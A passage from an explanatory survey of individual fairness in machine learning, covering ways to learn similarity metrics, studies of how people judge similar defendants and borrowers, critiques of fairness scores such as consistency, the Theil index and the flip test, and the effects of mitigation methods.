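The human effort required is a bigger obstacle. The proof assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, and the number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of people. One experiment used 120 artificial people and half of the 1.69 million possible triplets, or about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that would take one person about 2,300 hours. Ilvento's procedure would need about 830 triplet questions per representative for the same group, but the experts would also have to give numerical answers and make no mistakes.

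In all of Olson and colleagues' experiments, a computer supplied the answers using a randomly generated metric. Classifiers trained with the recovered metric were almost equally fair under the true one; their fairness scores differed by 0.14% to 0.60% in the main experiments. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it does not show that real experts have a stable metric in mind or that their mistakes are random. If experts consistently judge one group more harshly, the algorithm will learn their prejudice as part of the metric.

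### Learning from people who should count as alike

Mukherjee and colleagues start from groups of examples that people already agree to treat alike. Their first method, FACE, assumes that each example's features combine protected characteristics, relevant characteristics and random noise. If a group's members are alike in every relevant respect, most of the variation within the group must come from the protected characteristics. FACE finds the directions in which the group varies most and gives those directions zero weight in the metric.

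Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Embeddings learned from ordinary text can place European-American names closer to pleasant words than African-American names. The researchers gave FACE 1,200 popular New York baby names, reasoning that a program that screens CVs should treat all names alike, and ran seven standard tests for racial, gender and age associations. With 50 directions removed, FACE eliminated five of the seven associations, while two earlier correction methods eliminated none. Harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words, remained. One of the two associations that FACE failed to eliminate linked mathematics and the arts to male and female terms such as pronouns, which a list of names does little to capture.

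FACE needs little human effort if a suitable list exists, but it depends heavily on that list. One term in its error bound shrinks as the sample grows, but a second term does not, and it depends on how far the group's members differ in relevant ways. If the protected variation is at least five times as large as all the rest, the second term is 0.25. The user must also choose how many directions to remove.

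Their other method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the chance of a "comparable" label is 2/(1 + e^s), where s is the squared distance between the two examples. The chance is 100% when s is 0 and about 54% when s is 1. EXPLORE tolerates inconsistent labels better than FACE, but it learns less from each example. In the word experiment, it used 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of positive and negative words as not comparable. It also removed five of the seven associations.

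For the Adult dataset, Mukherjee and colleagues generated the labels from income, without asking anybody. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and counted people on opposite sides of that line as not comparable. They then trained a model to predict gender from the other features, and removed the direction it relied on. This takes almost no effort, but it makes past income the standard of similarity. A woman who earns $10,000 is comparable to a man who earns $49,000, while two people who earn just under and just over $50,000 are not comparable. If an employer underpaid a qualified woman, leaving her below the line while equally qualified men were above it, the labels mark her as not comparable to those men. Removing a gender direction also discards relevant information if, for example, weekly working hours help to predict both gender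 and repayment.

### Causal models and partial information

A causal metric is meant to separate the effects of a protected attribute from everything else about a person. Suppose a causal model implies that a woman in a particular job earns $5,000 less than she would as a man. The metric places a woman who earns $40,000 at distance zero from an otherwise identical man who earns $45,000, because the model predicts that she would have earned $45,000 as a man. Euclidean distance would count the $5,000 as a difference between them.

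This approach doesn't require thousands of comparisons, but somebody has to specify which features affect which others, and by how much. Different causal models can fit the same data and give different distances. The designer must also decide which effects to remove. If women work fewer paid hours because they do more childcare, the data can't show whether a bank should treat the lost income as a result of unfairness or as a real difference in ability to repay.

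Another approach starts with a few judgements about who is similar and uses a model to predict more. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks, such as users connected on a social media site, and assumes that similarity is known for only some pairs of users. The method alternates between training a model with a penalty for treating known similar pairs differently and using the model's output to predict which other pairs are similar. It adds the most probable pairs and some random ones, because without the random ones it rarely reaches people who were in no known pair at the start. In tests on six networks, it improved individual fairness with little loss of accuracy.

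Saving human effort this way risks circular reasoning, because the model's own output helps determine who counts as similar, and that decision then shapes the next version of the model. Similarity also weakens along a chain. An expert may find Ivers similar to Klein, and Klein similar to a fourth applicant, without finding Ivers similar to the fourth. The random links are even riskier because they train the model to treat two people alike without any evidence that they are.

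### Auditors who only object

In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) don't ask anyone to describe or compare distances. They assume an auditor who "knows unfairness when he sees it". In each round, a bank considers a small group of applicants and gives each a probability of receiving a loan. The auditor then points out every pair of applicants whose probabilities differ by more than their similarity justifies, but doesn't have to say by how much. The bank uses these objections and the results of its loans to improve its next decisions.

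The main measure of success is regret, the total amount by which the bank does worse than the best fixed policy that is fair in every round. Gillen and colleagues prove that regret after T rounds grows roughly with √T. Ignoring constants, regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. They also prove that the number of rounds with violations larger than any fixed tolerance stays below a limit that does not grow with T. Both results require a Mahalanobis metric and an auditor who never misses a violation.

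Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, drop both requirements. Their auditor needs to report only one unfair pair per round, if there is one, and its idea of similarity can take any form and change between rounds. When the auditor objects, the algorithm adds to its training data many copies of the applicant with the higher probability of repaying, marked as a defaulter, and equally many of the other applicant, marked as a good borrower. This pulls their probabilities together. With ten applicants per round and a tolerance of 0.1, the method needs at least 110 copies of each.

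The 2020 paper stated that both regret and the number of unfair rounds grow roughly with √T. A 2022 revision corrected an error in the proof, and the limit on unfair rounds now requires the extra assumption that, in rounds without an objection, the bank's policy is not much more accurate than the best fair policy. Otherwise, its accuracy gains in those rounds could offset many violations in others. Bechavod and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when each round's applicants resemble those in other rounds.

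Because auditors often disagree, *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows a panel of any size and any voting rule under which additional objections can never turn an unfair verdict into a fair one. The bank could act on a single objection or require a majority. For each pair of applicants, the panel's verdict then matches that of one particular auditor, so the single-auditor mathematics still applies. Regret grows with √T and violations with T^(3/4). In a more realistic version, the bank sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lent to, and the growth rates rise to T^(2/3) and T^(5/6).

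With all constants set to 1, the bounds allow the following numbers of violations:

| Growth of the bound | Per 100 rounds, after 10,000 rounds | Per 100 rounds, after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 1 | 0.1 |
| T^(3/4) | 10 | 3.2 |
| T^(5/6) | 22 | 10 |

These bounds guarantee that violations become rarer but not that they stop, and they allow the highest violation rate among the earliest applicants. The auditor also compares people only within the same round, so a bank could give two identical applicants very different chances if one applied on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Gillen and colleagues chose this limit so that a bank could correct its early mistakes, and they note that no algorithm could guarantee both low regret and few violations if comparisons extended across rounds. Somebody also has to inspect every round, which would take more than 16,000 hours for a million rounds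 at one minute each.

### What people say when researchers ask them

All these methods assume that people have reasonably stable views about similarity. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the study's quality checks. Participants all saw the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS dataset. For each one, they rated the risk of reoffending on a five-point scale, decided whether to grant bail and stated their confidence.

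The participants disagreed most about how to treat defendants they considered high-risk. On average, they granted bail to 43.1% of the defendants they considered likely to reoffend, but individual participants' rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%. For defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, the average was 18.9% and the range was 0% to 76.5%. People who agree on the facts about a defendant may therefore still disagree about how to treat that defendant.

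Wang and colleagues used the risk ratings to train three kinds of metric on 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics were only slightly better than Euclidean distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of similar defendants, but clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to that of a third. In a further test that replaced the human ratings with the COMPAS tool's own scores, the share of comparisons the metric got wrong fell by 0.02 to 0.05, from between 0.31 and 0.40. Wang and colleagues call this a large margin, but repeated runs varied by about as much.

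The study treated two defendants as similar if a participant gave them the same or nearly the same risk rating. Participants never judged similarity directly. They also earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched the defendant's record of reoffending. This encouraged them to predict what the dataset recorded, which depends partly on policing, rather than consider what would be fair. The results are therefore better evidence of how people estimate risk than of whom they think a court should treat alike.

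Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 participants, all with university degrees, directly whether it was fair for a model to label one defendant low-risk and a similar defendant high-risk. They chose 14 such pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories. In one pair, both faced a violent charge below the level of a felony and had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. One group of participants saw only criminal histories, and the others also saw the defendants' race, age group or sex.

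Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that if two people are similar, participants should call it unfair to give them opposite labels. If showing an extra feature made more participants call the difference fair, that would suggest the feature should not count towards similarity.

| Information shown | Ratings | Share rated fair |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 854 | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 798 | 55.9% |
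| Criminal history and age group | 840 | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 784 | 54.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest, between age and criminal history alone, had a p-value of 0.064 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.38 afterwards. In every group, more than half of the ratings accepted opposite labels for people the researchers had selected as similar, which suggests that participants and researchers often had different ideas of similarity. The overall rates don't show how much participants agreed about any one pair, because a rate near 50% could also arise if nearly everyone accepted some pairs and rejected others.

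Some participants explained their answers. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, participants called the difference in labels unfair and gave race no weight. In 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, they used age to justify the difference, often because they expected a younger person to commit more crimes.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similarity should take account of age and sex but ignore race. None of the three features had a significant effect in the experiment, so this conclusion rests mainly on legal and moral arguments. US courts examine distinctions by race most strictly, those by sex less strictly and those by age least. Age and sex are also associated with rates of violence. Some studies find the same for race, but Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that disadvantaged neighbourhoods explain the link, and argue that a fairness test should not build in the effects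 of past discrimination. They add that almost everyone would call it unfair if two defendants who differed only in race received opposite labels, and that a metric that included race might fail to flag the case.

Whether a feature should count towards similarity is a separate question from whether the model should use it to make predictions. Most participants (91.5%) wanted the model to use criminal history, but only 35.5% wanted it to use age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. A companion legal paper, *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), accordingly sets separate thresholds for the two uses. A court that followed both the participants' majority view and the researchers' conclusion would keep age out of the model but still consider it when checking whether the model treats similar defendants alike.

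### Do biased judges produce a biased metric?

If the people who supply the judgements are prejudiced, the metric will reflect their prejudice. Suppose loan officers think that a woman who has returned from a career break is very different from a man with the same income and savings. A metric learned from their answers will put the two far apart, so a bank can refuse her and accept him without violating individual fairness. A test that uses the same metric won't detect the problem, and an auditor who shares the officers' view won't object.

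Ilvento's main answer is to check for bias during questioning. The interviewer asks the arbiter whether a sensitive feature should affect a particular comparison. If the arbiter thinks it should not, other arbiters make the same comparison with the feature hidden or changed. A different answer suggests that the feature influenced the judgment. Ilvento admits that this is only a partial solution, because other details can reveal a person's race or sex, and because arbiters sometimes need sensitive information to judge fairly. The former public defender whom Bao and colleagues quote read the same arrest record differently depending on the man's race. An arbiter who couldn't see race would have to treat two such records as the same, and so would the metric that Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

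Another answer is to consult several arbiters with different backgrounds. Ilvento considers their disagreements useful because they point to specific cases the arbiters can discuss. One way to combine their views is to use the smallest distance that any arbiter gives for each pair of people. An arbiter who exaggerates the difference between two people then can't loosen the rule alone. Bechavod's panels can achieve something similar by acting on a single objection. But one arbiter who considers everyone alike could force the bank to treat all applicants almost equally. Neither rule helps if all the arbiters share a prejudice.

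Mukherjee and colleagues have a more modest aim. They believe that in many fields people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and that a metric can at least correct the biases everyone recognises. This is convincing for names on a CV but less so for bail, where 20 former jurors disagreed widely about defendants they had themselves placed in the same risk category.

The choice of arbiters remains open. Ilvento asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should appoint some of them and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias, but leaves both questions to public policy. If a bank learns a separate metric from each arbiter, it can add or remove arbiters later without starting again. Ilvento also argues that the bank may have to leave the decisions to people if the arbiters agree but no program can learn to reproduce their judgements.

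## How is individual fairness measured, and what do the scores miss?

A bank that uses a cut-off will almost always violate the Lipschitz condition, so researchers need to measure how far it falls short, but they have no standard score for this. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found that the most popular similarity-based measure, consistency, appeared in only four publications, and its reverse, inconsistency, in one more. Later papers often report several scores. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses three, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) uses a different three. PyPI's *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package*, a dashboard for exploring a classifier's decisions, computes five. These scores can rank the same decisions in opposite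 orders.

### Agreement with the nearest neighbours

Zemel and colleagues introduced consistency in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). It compares each person's prediction with the average prediction of the k people most like them:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

Here n is the number of people, ŷᵢ is person i's prediction (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal), and j runs over person i's k nearest neighbours. A score of 1 means everyone gets the same decision as all their neighbours.

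If distance is the difference in scores and k = 2, each of the eight loan applicants from the first section has two neighbours. With the bank's two cut-offs, Adams and Brook get loans, as do their neighbours, while Dunn, Gray and Hale are refused, as are their neighbours. All five have a gap of 0. Clark is refused while both neighbours, Evans and Ford, get loans, so Clark's gap is 1. Evans and Ford each get a loan but have one neighbour who does not, so each has a gap of 0.5. The gaps add up to 2, the average over eight people is 0.25, and consistency is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

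With a single cut-off of 0.60, Clark and Evans both get loans and Ford is refused. Ford has a gap of 1, and Clark and Evans have gaps of 0.5. Consistency is again 0.75, even though the single cut-off no longer treats two applicants who differ by 0.01 in opposite ways. Consistency uses distance only to pick the neighbours, so a neighbour 0.08 away counts as much as one 0.01 away. It also finds k neighbours for everybody, however isolated they are, so one of Adams's two neighbours is Evans, whose score is 0.23 lower.

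The score also misses unfairness that covers a whole neighbourhood. If the bank refuses everyone in the south of a city, and the distance includes postcode, most southern applicants will have only southern neighbours. Their consistency will be perfect because they and their neighbours are all refused.

### What a lottery scores

Suppose a bank ignores the applications and accepts each person with probability p by a separate random draw. On average, a share p of anyone's neighbours get loans. An accepted person (probability p) therefore has an expected gap of 1 − p, and a refused person (probability 1 − p) has an expected gap of p. The overall expected gap is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, so

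expected consistency of a lottery = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

| Acceptance rate | Consistency of a pure lottery |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A lottery that accepts 2% of applicants looks almost perfectly fair when measured by consistency, although it ignores which applicants are similar. A mitigation method that only lowers a lottery's acceptance rate from 40% to 20% raises its consistency from 0.52 to 0.68. A change in consistency is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how the acceptance rate changed.

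The chance level also affects comparisons between datasets. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) reports consistencies of 0.893 for an ordinary model trained on Adult and 0.880 for one trained on COMPAS, both with k = 5. If each model gives positive predictions at about the rate in the data, 24% for Adult and 45% for COMPAS, random predictions at those rates would score about 0.64 on Adult and 0.51 on COMPAS. The COMPAS model has the lower score, but it is 76% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 71% for the Adult model.

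### One name, several formulas

Published formulas for consistency differ enough to change the score. In an older documentation page for AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, the formula subtracts the sum of the k neighbours' predictions from the person's own prediction, then divides by k. With k = 5, a bank that refuses everybody scores 1, but a bank that approves everybody scores 0.2. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* prints the same formula. The formula in the current AIF360 documentation averages the neighbours' predictions first, which gives both banks a score of 1.

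Programs can also differ on whether a person counts as their own neighbour. If they do, one of the k predictions always agrees with the person's own, which shrinks every gap. With k = 5, a lottery with a 40% acceptance rate then scores about 0.62 instead of 0.52, and no classifier can score below 0.2. Among the eight applicants, the two cut-offs score 0.81 instead of 0.75. Neither version of the AIF360 formula specifies whether to include the person. fairdo, another Python package, uses a nearest-neighbour search from the scikit-learn library. That search leaves each person out if a program requests the neighbours of the stored data, but includes them if the program submits the same data again as a query. Zhao and Ng leave the person out.

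The score also depends on the number of neighbours. Zhao and Ng's untreated Adult model scores 0.893 with five neighbours, 0.876 with ten and 0.866 with fifteen. On COMPAS the scores are 0.880, 0.847 and 0.830. Surveys differ on which distance Zemel and colleagues used. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives it as Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences feature by feature, while the 2022 survey gives it as a weighted Euclidean distance.

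Some authors use "consistency" to mean other measures. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024) defines it over all pairs of people, weighted by their similarity, without using nearest neighbours. Elsewhere, "prediction consistency" means the flip test.

### What the average hides

Waller and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consistency*, object to the averaging. As Pérez-Peralta and colleagues summarise it, their concern is that an average can obscure how individuals are treated, and that the score is sensitive to the choice of distance. They start from a separate consistency score for each person which, for hard decisions, is simply the share of that person's neighbours who get the same decision. Zhao and Ng give the formulas for two summaries that Waller and colleagues propose:

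- The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose own consistency reaches a chosen threshold.
- Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the average of everybody's consistency, except that anyone below the threshold counts as 0.

Suppose every applicant at one bank has a consistency of 0.8, while at another bank 75% of applicants have a consistency of 1 and 25% have 0.2. Average consistency is 0.8 at both banks. With a threshold of 0.5, the Proportional Consistency Score is 1 at the first bank and 0.75 at the second. Balanced Conditioned Consistency is 0.8 at the first and 0.75 at the second.

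Zhao and Ng's untreated Adult model has an average consistency of 0.893, but 8.6% of people score below 0.5, meaning that at most two of their five nearest neighbours received the same prediction. On COMPAS the share is 9.6%. The difference between the two averages implies that people in this minority received the same prediction as only about a quarter of their neighbours on Adult, and slightly more on COMPAS.

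The new summaries keep some of the old weaknesses. They still count a distant neighbour as much as a close one, so they can't distinguish the bank's two cut-offs from its single cut-off. A bank that refuses everybody still gets a perfect fairness score. The summaries also compare yes-or-no decisions rather than the applicants' scores. If the cut-off is 0.60, the decisions for applicants with scores of 0.59 and 0.61 count as disagreeing completely, while those for applicants with scores of 0.61 and 0.99 count as agreeing.

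Scoring predicted probabilities instead of hard decisions can change who appears badly treated. Zhao and Ng ranked people by Waller and colleagues' measure and again by their own, which compares predicted probabilities within a fixed distance. The correlation between the rankings was 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS, where they were essentially unrelated. The two measures also choose neighbours differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

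### The Theil index

The Theil index comes from economics, where it measures income inequality. Speicher and colleagues (2018) proposed applying the family of indices to which it belongs, generalised entropy, to the benefits people get from a classifier. The usual definition of a person's benefit is

b = prediction − label + 1

A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, a wrongful refusal gives 0 and a wrongful approval gives 2. With μ as the average benefit, the index is

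T = (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ)

where a person with no benefit contributes 0 to the sum. The index is 0 when everybody benefits equally, and higher values mean more inequality.

Suppose a bank decides on four loan applicants and makes one mistake. If it wrongly refuses someone, the benefits are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, and T = ln(4/3), or about 0.288. If it wrongly approves someone, the benefits are 1, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1.25, and T is about 0.054. The wrongful refusal therefore counts more than five times as much as the wrongful approval. This may suit some decisions, but the formula also assigns twice the benefit of a correct decision to a loan that someone can't repay.

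The index doesn't take into account how similar applicants are. Under the bank's two cut-offs, the index for the eight applicants is 0.35. If the bank refused Adams and lent to Clark instead, the index would stay at 0.35, because both would have repaid. Yet Adams has the highest income, the lowest debts and the best score of the eight. The index depends on how many people the bank misjudges in each direction, not on which people it misjudges.

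The index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. With the two cut-offs, the average benefit is 1 in both groups, so all of the 0.35 is inequality within groups. Two groups can therefore have equal averages while people within them are treated unequally, but the index doesn't show whether those people were alike.

### The largest Lipschitz ratio

The score closest to the original definition is the largest ratio of prediction difference to distance, which Zuo and Khalili used to compare cut-offs. It is the smallest value of L for which the classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition on a given dataset. The table gives this ratio and the other scores for the eight applicants under four lending rules. Higher is fairer for consistency, and lower is fairer for the other two.

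| Rule | Wrong decisions | Consistency (k = 2) | Theil index | Largest Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cut-offs, 0.70 and 0.50 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 100 |
| One cut-off, 0.60 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 12.5 |
| Approve everyone | 4 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 |

Only the ratio depends on how close Clark and Evans are. It falls from 100 to 12.5 under the single cut-off, because the closest pair with opposite decisions is now Clark and Ford, who are 0.08 apart. Approving everyone scores better than the single cut-off on all three measures, although it makes twice as many mistakes. Refusing everyone gets the best possible score on two of the measures and the worst on the third.

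The ratio depends on only one pair, so it would still be 100 if the bank with two cut-offs also began refusing Adams. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the ratios, which is more stable but ignores the worst 1% of pairs. Like Rothblum and Yona's relaxed definition, it can therefore miss a few people whom a bank treats unfairly compared with everybody else.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call a model individually fair if the result is at most 1. That limit means little unless someone justifies the units of distance, because recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars can bring almost any model's result below 1.

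### Changing only the protected attribute

The flip test changes a person's recorded sex or race, leaves every other entry alone and checks whether the prediction changes. The result is usually the share of people whose prediction stays the same. The test needs no similarity metric beyond the judgement that two people who differ only in the protected attribute are alike. The 2022 survey calls a failure on this test "causal discrimination".

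The test does detect the bank's two cut-offs. Clark, Evans and Ford have scores between 0.50 and 0.70, so each would get a different decision in the other group. Only five of the eight applicants therefore pass the test. With a single cut-off, all eight pass, as long as the score itself doesn't depend on group.

A model that never receives the protected attribute always passes the flip test, because changing that attribute can't change the model's output. Suppose 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 live in the north of a city, and a bank lends to everybody in the north and nobody in the south. It accepts 90% of one group and 10% of the other, yet every applicant passes the flip test. A bank can therefore get a perfect result by deleting the protected attribute from its data, even if the remaining columns encode the same information.

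Flipping one entry can also produce records that make no sense. The Adult dataset lists some men as husbands, so changing only their sex produces female husbands. Zhao and Ng report one score for flipping race and gender and another for flipping the spouse entry, but a model may combine dozens of weaker clues to race or gender that neither test changes.

In *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024) tested how informative a high flip score is. They call this score Prediction Consistency. Using the German Credit dataset, they compared a standard statistical model with two models trained with a penalty for treating similar borrowers differently.

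| Model | Same prediction after flipping sex | After flipping age group | After flipping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.940 | 0.920 | 0.880 |
| First penalised model | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.915 |
| Second penalised model | 0.963 | 0.937 | 0.891 |

The model without a penalty already scored between 0.88 and 0.94. For each flip, only one of the two penalised models did significantly better. A score above 0.9 is therefore poor evidence that a fairness method worked.

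Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues propose measuring directly how much a fairness penalty improves a model. They take pairs of similar borrowers in which one repaid and the other did not, and count how often the model gives both the same prediction. They reason that the recorded outcomes would push a model to separate such a pair, so equal predictions are a gain in fairness. The normalised fairness gain is this share minus the share for the same model without the penalty. The penalised models scored 0.312 and 0.303 before the subtraction and 0.027 and 0.019 after it, so nearly all of the apparent fairness was there without the penalty.

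The subtraction is sensible, but the experiment barely tests similarity, because the researchers set the threshold so that every pair counted as similar. A model gives the same yes-or-no prediction to two people with opposite outcomes only when it is wrong about exactly one of them, so the score depended only on the model's mistakes. The error rates reported for the first penalised model imply that it gives the same prediction to about 74% of pairs with opposite outcomes, which make up 31% of all pairs. The published 0.312 therefore seems to be a share of all pairs, although the formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs with opposite outcomes.

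A model can also increase its fairness gain by making more mistakes. Both penalised models missed about three-quarters of the positive cases, compared with about half for the ordinary model. The study covers only one small dataset, and its sex flips rely on a code that cannot be used to recover a borrower's sex. The study supports the warning about high flip scores better than it supports the new measure.

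### What would have happened to the same person?

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017, asks what the classifier would have predicted if the person had belonged to the other group from the start. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* gives a common reason for looking at causes: the 2026 paper warns that measures based only on observed data can obscure how a sensitive attribute affects a prediction. In symbols, the requirement is

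P(Ŷ_{A←a} = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = 1 | X = x, A = a)

where X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ_{A←a′} is the prediction they would have received if their protected attribute had been a′. A causal model has to supply the right-hand side, because nobody can observe it.

Unlike the flip test, counterfactual fairness lets other features change too. In the earlier example, a woman earns $40,000 but would have earned $45,000 as a man. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who earns at least $42,000. The flip test changes her sex but leaves her income at $40,000, so the bank refuses her either way and the rule passes. Counterfactual fairness compares her with the man she would have been, who earns $45,000 and gets the loan, so the rule fails.

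The bank could add $5,000 to every woman's income before applying the cut-off. The woman then gets her loan, as her male counterpart would, and the rule is counterfactually fair if the causal model is right. But the rule now fails the flip test, because the bank refuses a man with a recorded income of $40,000 and approves a woman with the same recorded income. Each rule passes one test and fails the other, and choosing between the tests means deciding whether a man and a woman with the same recorded income of $40,000 are similar.

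Researchers dispute whether counterfactual fairness adds much to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter argued in 2023 that the two are "basically" the same. One direction of the argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If each woman has the same chance of a loan as she would have had as a man, then women's acceptance rate equals the rate those women would have had as men. If men and women differ only in ways that their sex causes, that rate is also men's actual acceptance rate, so demographic parity holds. In the example, the $5,000 correction equalises acceptance rates when a $5,000 gap is the only difference between men's and women's incomes.

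Silva, one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, rejected its equivalence to demographic parity in 2024. The argument above holds only if nothing else makes the two groups different, which may not be true of loan applicants. If women apply only when they are unusually confident of repaying, the women in the bank's files differ from the men in ways that the bank's correction won't remove. Even in populations where counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, the reverse doesn't follow, because counterfactual fairness also restricts which individuals the bank may choose. A bank that lent to the richest half of men and the poorest half of women would accept half of each group, but almost every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other sex.

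### Evidence that names the person harmed

Ben-David and colleagues argue that a measure of individual fairness should allow a person to prove a complaint. In their opening example, a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. The applicant's success shows that the university made a mistake, but to show that it was unfair, the applicant needs to point to somebody with lower grades who got in.

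They formalize this by requiring that every unfair classifier have an evidence set, a group of at most k people whose features, outcomes and decisions prove the unfairness however the classifier treats everybody else. The limit k is fixed in advance. For the Lipschitz condition, k is 2, because once Clark and Evans have received opposite decisions despite being almost identical, no further decisions can make the classifier fair. Demographic parity has no such evidence sets. Suppose a bank has accepted two of four applicants in one group and one of four in the other. If two more people from the second group apply and the bank accepts both, each group has an acceptance rate of 50%, even though no earlier decision has changed. The original eight decisions therefore can't prove that the classifier violates parity in a larger population.

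Proving a violation of individual fairness may take more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that anyone who lies between accepted applicants should also be accepted. If a bank uses only a credit score and approves people at 640 and 660, it should also approve someone at 650. Proving a violation then takes three people: two who were accepted and one between them who was rejected. With d features, it takes at most d + 2 people.

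They also require every evidence set to identify who was mistreated. Dwork and colleagues' condition is symmetrical, so it shows that Clark and Evans were treated differently but not that Clark was the one who lost out. Adding the judgement that a loan is better than a refusal fixes this. Suppose two applicants count as similar if their scores are within 0.10 of each other. Under the two cut-offs, Clark is the only one of the eight applicants who was refused while someone similar got a loan. Under the single cut-off, it is Ford. Consistency is 0.75 in both cases, even though the harmed applicant belongs to group 0 in the first and group 1 in the second.

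Averaging these individual complaints within each group shows whether one group has more of them. The average can be traced back to particular people, unlike a difference in acceptance rates. One version scores each person by the probability that a random sample of other people's decisions would contain evidence for a complaint. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 650, about 18% of the population were treated better than an applicant at 649 by more than the Lipschitz condition allows. If that applicant saw ten randomly chosen decisions, the chance of finding at least one of these people would be about 86%.

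Even when summary scores account for the direction of unfairness, they can differ on how serious it is. Ben-David and colleagues consider a bank that accepts one person from a group of similar people and refuses all the others. If the group has 100 people, 99% are mistreated, but the bank could make the classifier fair by changing one decision and refusing the person it had accepted. Minimising the number of changes would therefore make that person worse off and help nobody.

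An evidence set still depends on agreement about which applicants are similar, or at least about how they rank. It also requires access to other people's files. Clark could make a strong case by citing Evans's income, debts and loan decision, but a refused borrower doesn't normally see that information.

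## What happened to individual fairness when standard mitigation methods were tested?

In comparative experiments since 2020, standard mitigation methods raised individual fairness scores in some tests and lowered them in others, though they usually narrowed the gaps between groups. Several of the largest gains in individual fairness came from models that had begun to give nearly everyone the same prediction.

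### What three common methods do to two similar applicants

Reweighing is a pre-processing method. It gives each past loan a weight that depends only on the borrower's group and on whether the borrower repaid. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, give the formula as

W(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a and Y = y)

The top line is the share of borrowers who would be in group a with outcome y if group and repayment were unrelated. The bottom line is the actual share. Suppose a bank has records of 100 loans:

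| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 45 loans, weight 0.80 | 15 loans, weight 1.60 |
| Group 1 | 15 loans, weight 1.60 | 25 loans, weight 0.64 |

In the raw records, 75% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1 repaid. With the weights, both rates are 60%. The bank then trains its model on the weighted records, so a mistake on a heavily weighted loan counts more.

If Clark and Evans, the nearly identical applicants from the earlier example, were among the borrowers who repaid, Evans's record would count twice as much as Clark's. The effect on new applicants depends on the model. If the model lowered scores for group 1 before reweighing, it will probably lower them less afterward, which brings the scores of similar people from different groups closer together. If it never used group membership, it will give Clark and Evans nearly equal scores before and after reweighing. Reweighing doesn't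 remove the jump at the bank's cut-off in either case.

Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method that trains two models against each other. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that targets equalised odds. A classifier predicts who will repay, and an adversary predicts each person's group from that prediction and the true outcome. Training adjusts the classifier to keep its predictions accurate while making the adversary less accurate. The penalty depends on how predictions are distributed across the two groups and has no term for the distance between two applicants.

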